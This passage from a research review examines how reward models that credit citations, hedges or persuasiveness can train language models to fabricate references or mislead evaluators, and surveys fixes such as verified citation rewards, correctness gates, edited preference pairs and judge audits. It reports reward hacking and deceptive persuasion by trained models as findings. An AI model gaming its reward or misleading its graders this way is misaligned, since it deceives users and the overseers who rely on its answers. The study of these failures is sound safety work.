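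Naboulsi checked how much the number of citations matters by holding it fixed. In the analysis with fifteen checkpoints, asking for citations had raised the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base ones. After the adjustment, that ratio fell to 2.28. But the extra citations could themselves come from reward hacking, since a reward that counts citations without checking them should produce more citations of no better quality.

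A rival explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the models were following instructions, as post-training teaches them to do. They had no way to look anything up, and a model that has to supply two sources from memory may invent them to comply. Naboulsi concedes that the length prompt can't separate this from reward hacking. The result of another prompt in the study also fits this explanation. When the models were told that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, only 31.9 per cent of answers had a citation, compared with 67.7 per cent for the question alone.

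Naboulsi also tested whether a judge that never checks sources would favour the post-trained models. The judge was a simple statistical model based only on the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors' names and journals looked. In comparisons between the base and final versions of OLMo 2, it scored the final version's answer higher 85.8 per cent of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, that fell to 51.6 per cent, with ties counted as half. The final version's advantage therefore came almost entirely from the number of citations rather than how convincing they looked.

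The result shows that a crude reward could favour fabrication, but Naboulsi built this judge for the test, and no developer had used it in training. It rewarded quantity, but the experts' votes on citations showed that not all real judges do.

The labels are uncertain. A language model with web search decided whether most of the citations existed, and Naboulsi was the only person who checked its labels. In a sample of 150 citations, the automated process caught 78 per cent of the fabrications, and 78 per cent of the citations it labelled fabricated really were. The labelling also became stricter partway through the work, with the share of citations the model labelled fabricated rising from 37 to 49 per cent and staying there. Naboulsi couldn't establish why. Tests found no sign that this shift affected some training stages more than others, so the differences between stages are more trustworthy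 than the exact percentages.

The largest gap is that Naboulsi compared existing models and never varied a reward. The study can show that post-trained models fabricate more, but not that credit for citations is the cause. It also covers only open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters and no search tool, so its fabrication rates don't carry over to current frontier systems.

### Convincing people without being right

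A reward that credits answers for looking good might also teach a policy to defend wrong answers more persuasively. Wen and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans Via RLHF*, which Naboulsi considers the closest earlier result. In one experiment, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In another, a model wrote computer programs. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks.

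Researchers who later tried to build on the story experiment found serious problems in its code. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, so the policy usually didn't have enough information to determine the right answer. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, without the story. When the researchers reran the original code, the policy picked the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

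They then trained a newer model with a longer context window, let it reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. This time, accuracy rose with the reward. When they restored the restrictions but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result seems to have depended on more than the missing text.

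Wen and colleagues replied that shortening texts is common in practice, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with too little time to read it. The second point is reasonable, and it describes judges of citations fairly well, since they often don't open the source. Shortening the story is harder to defend, because a policy without the evidence has no honest way to improve its score, so training can only make its answers more persuasive.

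The most informative test for citations would give the policy the full text but withhold it from the reward model, as when a model can search but the judge doesn't click the links. The rerun changed both models' access together, so it can't show what would happen in that case. It also left out the human evaluators and didn't repeat the programming experiment. Wen and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, although their critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

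### From a bad habit to a general one

A developer may not notice the damage if the final test rewards the same features as the training judge. The model that Wang and colleagues rewarded for praising itself scored almost 10 points lower on the instruction-following test than the one trained on the rubric score alone. But on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, it scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the model trained without the bonus. The researchers suspect that the judge in that test gave higher scores to the same habits. If so, a model that pads its answers with references could also rank above a more careful one on a leaderboard.

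A more speculative worry is that a policy rewarded for empty citations will learn to please graders in general. The best support comes from outside the study of citations. Naboulsi reports that Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 tasks chosen because they were open to reward hacking. The model's bad behaviour spread well beyond those tasks, yet it scored about the same as before on standard alignment checks. Credit for citations, by contrast, is one small part of a larger reward. Naboulsi notes that the broad rise in fabrication would fit a general disposition to please graders, but gives the idea no weight as evidence.

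The claim that such training teaches a model to lie is also conjecture. Naboulsi found that a simple classifier could distinguish real from fabricated citations using the internal activations of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, scoring 0.89 where guessing scores 0.5. But a classifier trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones did no better than chance on the same citations. The model's activations differ when it invents a reference, but that doesn't mean it knows the reference is false, let alone that it intends to deceive.

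## Ways to tie the credit to truth

Under conditional credit, a feature of an answer earns credit only when a check shows that it serves its purpose there. Developers can check each citation before rewarding it, reward other features only when the answer is true, retrain the reward model on edited answers, or test a judge before using it in training.

### Checking the citation first

A citation check first confirms that the source exists. This is easy when the policy uses a search tool, because the system can keep a list of everything the tool returned and reject any reference that isn't on it. Then a natural language inference model or a prompted judge checks whether the cited passage supports the claim.

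*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simple reward of this kind, called Ground-GRPO. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a training algorithm that scores several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model receives a question and a set of documents, which it cites by number. A statement that contains the correct answer earns 0.5. It earns another 0.5 if its citation supports it and loses 0.5 if the citation is wrong. Citations on other statements earn nothing.

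Under this rule, answer A about Fleming would earn 1, and answer B, which gives only "1929", would earn 0.5. An answer with the right year and the made-up Lancet article would earn 0, no more than a false answer. Because the gain and the loss are equal, adding a citation raises the expected score only if the chance that it supports the answer is above 50 per cent.

A second stage of training adds questions that the documents can't answer and rewards the model for declining them. Sim and colleagues tested three models on three question sets, with and without written reasoning before the answer. A combined score for correctness, refusals and citations rose by an average of 11.5 points with reasoning and 7.0 without. But on one question set, the correctness score of Qwen3-4B without reasoning fell from 62.5 to 51.3. Because the training rewarded several things at once, this drop can't be attributed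 to the citation reward alone, but it shows that checking citations doesn't guarantee more correct answers.

Ground-GRPO needs questions with known answers. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write long research reports, for which there is no single correct answer to match. Their citation reward splits a report into claims and has a judge score each one twice. The recall score r is 1 if the cited passages fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it, and 0 if they don't. The precision score p is 1 if the passages are relevant and 0 otherwise. A claim without a citation gets a precision of 1, and a recall of 1 or 0 depending on whether it could do without one. The two scores combine into

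f = 2rp / (r + p)

with f set to 0 when both are 0. The citation reward is then

0.6 × average f + 0.4 × share of cited passages that the search tool really returned

The table applies this formula to the Fleming answers, treating each as a report with one claim that needs a citation. It assumes the search tool returned Fleming's two papers and, for the last row, a web page that gives the wrong year.

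| Answer | Support score f | Share of cited passages that exist | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1929, Fleming's penicillin paper | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B: 1929, no citation | 0 | – | 0 |
| C: 1922, Fleming's lysozyme paper | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| D: 1922, imaginary Lancet article | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1922, web page that wrongly says 1922 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The fabricated citation rightly gets no credit. But the irrelevant one in C gets 0.4 because it is real, so adding it scores higher than leaving the claim uncited. DR Tulu also has a format reward, and 30 per cent of that goes to any answer with at least one correctly formatted citation. Shao and colleagues report that the format reward reached its maximum early in training and contributed little afterwards, as one would expect of a reward for including the right elements.

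*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapts this citation reward and adds some credit for using up to six different sources and for spreading them through the report. Under its formulas, a single real but irrelevant citation in an otherwise uncited report adds about 0.10 to a total reward of at most 1. Most of that comes from the existence check and the format reward. The part that depends on support is worth at most 0.12, so an agent can earn nearly as much for citing a real source as for citing sources that support its claims. A developer could fix this by multiplying the existence score by the support score instead of adding them.

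### Switching the citation reward off

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision from 65.3 to 90.5 and its citation recall from 51.6 to 71.6 on a test of scientific literature reviews. To see whether the citation reward was still needed late in training, Shao and colleagues trained two copies of the model from step 650 to step 1,300, one with the reward and one without.

| Test | With citation reward | Without |
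|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health) | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA (academic questions) | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| ScholarQA (literature reviews) | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| DeepResearchBench (general reports) | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

Switching the reward off left the average 0.6 points higher, a small difference that could be chance with one run of each kind. Shao and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly from their rubrics, which a language model rewrote during training to fit what the policy was getting right and wrong. But both copies had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so we can't tell from this test whether the reward was unnecessary from the start. The ScholarQA score, which includes citation quality, held up after the reward was removed, so the model probably kept citing. This suggests that a developer might use a citation reward to teach citing and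 then remove it, which leaves the policy less time to find ways around the check.

A report can pass a support check by copying a source word for word, even if the copied passage doesn't answer the question. Shao and colleagues give verbatim copying as an example of a trick that their evolving rubrics can penalise.

### Supported but false

Support checks also have a more basic gap, shown in the last row of the table of Fleming answers. A false claim passes if the cited source makes the same mistake. The earlier answer that dated the first iPhone to 1967 would get full marks for its citations.

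A rubric can catch some of these errors if it states the facts. A wrong year would satisfy the item "says when Fleming reported penicillin" but not "gives the year 1929". Shao and colleagues found that when a language model wrote rubric items from memory, only 22 per cent stated a specific fact, compared with 56 per cent when it searched for documents first.

Zhu and colleagues went further and collected the evidence before writing the question. A language model split a broad topic into narrower questions, retrieved documents for each, and used the results to write one research question and its rubric. The judge saw the supporting documents along with each factual rubric item. In short training runs on the same questions, models trained with these rubrics averaged 67.1 on three tests, compared with 64.8 for rubrics written from memory and 63.3 for rubrics based on a single search.

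But the facts in such a rubric also come from documents. If an error in a document gets into the rubric, the judge will mark the correct answer wrong, and training will teach the policy the error.

### Making truth a condition

An ordinary rubric adds up scores for several items, and truth is just one of them. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted items, one of which is truth. A false answer that meets the other nine scores 0.9, while a true answer that meets only six of them scores 0.7, so training favours the false one. A developer can prevent this with a gate, which multiplies the whole sum by 1 if the answer is true and by 0 if it is false. The false answer then scores 0, and the true one still scores 0.7.

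Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, used a gate to train agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. These questions require several linked facts, such as "In what year did the scientist who discovered lysozyme first report penicillin?" A language model breaks the question into separate statements with blanks: X discovered lysozyme, and X first reported penicillin in year Y. A judge then checks each statement in three steps:

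1. The answer must name whatever fills the blanks, here Fleming and the year.
2. The cited web pages must support the completed statement.
3. The statement must connect to the final answer through other supported statements, so that an agent can't earn credit for a true fact about somebody irrelevant.

The citation score is the share of statements that pass all three steps. The agent receives

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (citation score / best citation score in the group)

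where "correct" is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer therefore earns nothing for its citations, however good they are. The system also reads no more than 20 cited pages per answer, so that an agent can't raise its score by citing hundreds.

The table gives the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter agent on four sets of search questions, calculated from the paper's results.

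| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.3% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 28.7% |
| Citation credit for correct answers only (the gate) | 36.6% |
| The gate, without the check that statements connect to the answer | 31.9% |
| Citation credit for all answers | 27.1% |

Citation credit helped considerably when the gate was in place. An agent that received the credit without the gate was less accurate than one that received no citation credit, even though a judge had checked every citation. Zhang and colleagues explain that when a group contains few correct answers, a wrong answer with well-supported citations can score above the group's average, and training then reinforces it.

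These tests allowed the agents twice as much text as they had in training. At the training length, rewarding only correct answers did improve accuracy, from 22.8 to 27.8 per cent, though the gated agent reached 32.8. The agent rewarded only for correct answers had learned shortcuts, such as settling on an answer after checking the last few clues, which seem to have kept it from using the extra text. In the larger, 30-billion-parameter model, on questions that every version got right, rewarding only correct answers reduced the number of pages cited per answer from 3.8 to 3.5, while training with the gate raised it to 4.3.

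### A gate without a known answer

Many questions have no known answer to serve as a gate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a September paper on medical advice, proposes a method called ProRubric that sorts the items of an ordinary rubric into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every item in it:

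reward = Σ (weight of group × 1 if all its items hold, otherwise 0) / total weight

Each group also has a failure clause, which voids the group's credit if the answer does something specific, such as delaying urgent care, whatever else it contains.

The paper compares two scores. Coverage measures how many items of a detailed rubric an answer meets. Appropriateness is based on physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

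| Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 | 65.2 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 62.6 |
| Trained with ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 |

The model trained on the sum answered a question about a baby with a fever in 10,900 characters, and its answer failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The ProRubric model's answer was 5,300 characters long and met both. Cutting the first model's answers by 42 per cent left their appropriateness unchanged, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

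ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the model lost when trained on the sum, so the trained model was still much worse on this measure than the untrained one. It isn't clear that the grouping caused this recovery. Training recovered about the same share, nearly 40 per cent, when the judge gave a single score for the whole ungrouped list of items. Grouping the original items without rewriting them recovered a third. None of these methods gives a fixed reward for each item, and this may matter more than the gate. On graduate-level science questions, ProRubric did slightly worse than the sum (43.9 against 44.7).

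The method also adds up the scores of different groups. If a rubric put "gives the year 1929" in one group and "cites a source" in another, an answer with the wrong year would still earn credit for citing a source. To make all credit depend on truth, the developer would have to include truth in every group or multiply the total score by it.

### When the judge of truth is wrong

The truth judge's verdict affects the score much more with a gate than with a sum. This does little damage if the judge's errors are random. If it accepts one in ten false answers and rejects one in ten true ones, the false answer in the ten-item example now averages 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 and the true one 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the true answer still scores much higher.

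Errors that depend on the citation are more dangerous. Suppose a false answer meets eight of the nine other items but has no citation, and the judge would accept it 10 per cent of the time. If the answer included an invented reference, the judge would accept it 50 per cent of the time.

| Scoring | Average without the reference | Average with it | Gain from inventing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
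| Gate | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The gate roughly triples the reward for the invention, because an answer now gets the other credit only if the judge of truth rates it true. A developer can reduce this risk by removing the citations before the judge assesses whether the claim is true, and checking them separately. Zhang and colleagues largely avoid it because their judge of truth only has to compare the final answer with a known one.

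A gate also makes the judge's consistent errors about a subject more harmful. If the judge's information is out of date, a newer, correct answer scores 0, whereas in a sum it would lose only a tenth of the total. Training then pushes the policy strongly toward the outdated answer.

A gate can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If the policy has a 10 per cent chance of answering a question correctly and the algorithm compares eight attempts, all eight will be wrong 43 per cent of the time. They then all score 0, so none is reinforced. Long answers need a separate gate for each claim, because a single gate for the whole report would deny credit to nineteen true, well-sourced claims if the twentieth were false.

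### Teaching the reward model with edited pairs

Developers who use an ordinary reward model can try to correct the model itself by adding pairs of answers to its preference data. They take an answer, change one feature, and label the pair according to whether the change matters. The correct answer, "1929", should beat "1922" when both cite the same paper. "1922" with no citation should tie with "1922" plus a decorative footnote, or beat it if the footnote is fabricated.

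Crome, which Srivastava and colleagues introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), uses both kinds of pair. A language model lists the qualities that should determine an answer's score on a given question, then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of those respects. Other pairs differ mainly in features that should not affect the score, and are labeled "tie". Reward models trained this way were more accurate on RewardBench than ordinary ones. But the language model could list citations as one of the qualities, and the new pairs would then strengthen the credit for them.

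Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, chose five unwanted features themselves: length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They wrote pairs of answers that differed in one of these features and found that reward models favored the answer with more of that feature more often than people did. Further training on pairs in which that answer was marked as worse brought the models closer to human preferences. The study did not test citations or hedges, but the method could plausibly work for them too, because an unread reference can make an answer seem more authoritative, as jargon does, and a hedge can make a claim harder to prove wrong, as vagueness does.

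Tie labels reduce a bias gradually. In the earlier invented example, a 75 per cent preference for cited answers led to a credit of about 1.1. If the developer adds an equal number of tied pairs, and the reward model can't distinguish the two sets, the fitted preference falls to the average of 0.75 and 0.5, which is 0.625. The credit then falls to ln(0.625/0.375), or about 0.51. With three times as many tied pairs as original ones, the credit is still about 0.25. It reaches zero only if the developer removes or relabels the original pairs.

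Ties alone would also take away the credit for Fleming's real paper in answer A. The reward model therefore needs pairs in which a supporting citation beats an irrelevant one. But it can't learn this distinction for obscure references from the text alone, so the developer would have to add the cited passage, or the result of a database search, to its input.

Correcting for one feature can also move the problem to another. In Lamparth and colleagues' May 2026 paper, a length penalty made a policy overconfident, possibly because hedges add words, so a length penalty also penalizes hedging. Similarly, a policy that no longer gets credit for citations could start using more technical vocabulary or a more confident tone. Developers who correct for one feature should therefore measure the others, and the share of answers that are true, before and after training.

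### Auditing the judge

These corrections are hard to plan without knowing what a judge rewards. An audit reveals this by editing answers in the same way, but only to measure how the score changes. The table lists suggested edits for answer A, which gives the right year and cites Fleming's penicillin paper.

| Edit to answer A | What a good judge should do |
|---|---|
| Rephrase the answer without changing its meaning | Leave the score unchanged |
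| Remove the citation | Lower the score somewhat |
| Replace the paper with the one on lysozyme | Lower it below the version with no citation |
| Replace the paper with the imaginary Lancet article | Lower it below the version with no citation |
| Move the citation to a sentence it doesn't support | Lower it |
| Add four more good sources for the year | Leave it about the same |
| Change the year to 1922 and keep the citation | Lower it most of all |

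The rephrased version is a control that shows how much the score moves when only the wording changes. Every edit except the last keeps the claim the same, so any change beyond this background level must come from the citation. The last edit changes the claim and keeps the citation. If a judge's score changes more for a missing footnote than for a wrong year, it will train a policy to prioritize footnotes over accuracy.

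*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an audit of this kind on the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table shows how many points each edit added under three rewards: the ordinary sum, the same items in all-or-nothing groups, and ProRubric with its failure clauses.

| Edit | Sum | Groups only | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
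| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rephrasing moved each reward by about 1 point. Under the sum, deleting the most important advice changed the reward no more than rewording did, while mentioning something relevant in passing earned 7.3 points. These figures predict the kind of answer the model went on to write, and the developer could have obtained them before training. Under ProRubric, an answer can still make up for losing its key advice by naming one more item.

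An audit should also check that the judge detects errors. Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each, such as names and dates, with plausible false ones. The judge failed to score the original above the altered version in 6.1 per cent of cases when the rubrics were written from evidence collected in advance, and in 13.2 per cent when they were based on a search for the finished question. A single wrong year is presumably harder to catch than several false facts.

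Comparing a judge's citation checks with those of human readers is also useful. Zhang and colleagues reviewed their judge's decisions on 164 statements by hand and agreed with 95.1 per cent of them. The statements came from only ten of the agent's attempts, all written before reinforcement learning. The judge may be less accurate later, because training favours whatever it accepts. A developer should therefore repeat the audit on new answers as the policy changes.

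### Right verdict, wrong reason

An audit that checks only scores can miss a judge that is right by luck. If a judge prefers A to D because A has the correct year, that preference will carry over to other questions. If it prefers A because the British Journal of Experimental Pathology sounds more impressive than The Lancet, it reaches the same verdict, but the policy learns nothing useful from it.

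*R-Align* (2026) addresses this problem in judges that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. It compares those reasons with a reference explanation and counts how often a judge makes the right choice for reasons that don't match. Even capable judges often did this, and those that did it more tended to produce worse policies when used in training. R-Align then trains the judge to match the reference reasons as well as the verdict.

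For citations, a reference explanation might be that answer A is better because it gives the correct year and its source confirms that year. A judge that praised both answers for being "well referenced" would fail, whichever one it chose.

However, a judge's written reasons don't always reveal what produced its verdict. One of Yin and colleagues' judges identified a reference as fabricated and still chose the answer that cited it. A judge could also learn to write the expected explanation while its choice still depended on the footnote. Editing the answer tests that dependence directly, so a developer should use both written reasons and edits, and trust the edits when the results conflict.

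### The Fleming answers under three kinds of credit

The earlier rubric for the Fleming question gave 5 points for the year 1929, 3 for a citation and 2 for a hedge, then divided the total by 10. Flat credit gives the points for each of these that appears in the answer. Verified credit gives the 3 points only if the source exists and supports the claim, and the 2 points only if the policy's record on similar questions justifies the doubt. The table assumes that it does. Gated credit uses the verified score but sets it to 0 if the year is wrong.

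| Answer | Flat | Verified | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1929, Fleming's penicillin paper | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B: 1929 alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1929, imaginary Lancet article | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: 1922, Fleming's lysozyme paper | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| D: 1922, imaginary Lancet article | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1922, web page that wrongly says 1922 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| E: 1929, hedge | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
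| F: 1922, same hedge | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Verification removes the credit for the irrelevant and fabricated citations, but only the gate removes it for the mistaken web page. None of the three methods gives A full marks, because the rubric requires a hedge even though Fleming's own paper settles the question. Checking the features more carefully won't fix this fault in the rubric.

Neither verification nor the gate penalizes a fabricated reference. The developer could subtract 3 points for each one, as Ground-GRPO in effect does for bad citations on correct statements. The right year with the imaginary Lancet article would then score 0.2, well below the bare "1929". But D would still score 0 if the penalty were inside the gate, since multiplying by 0 cancels penalties as well as credit. Training would then do little to discourage a policy that is usually wrong about a subject from inventing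 sources for it. The penalty therefore has to apply after the gate, which would bring D down to −0.3.

Credit for hedging also has to stay outside the gate. In the last column, a hedge adds 0.2 to a right answer and nothing to a wrong one, so the policy earns credit for doubt only when the doubt was unnecessary. A proper scoring rule on stated confidence avoids this problem.
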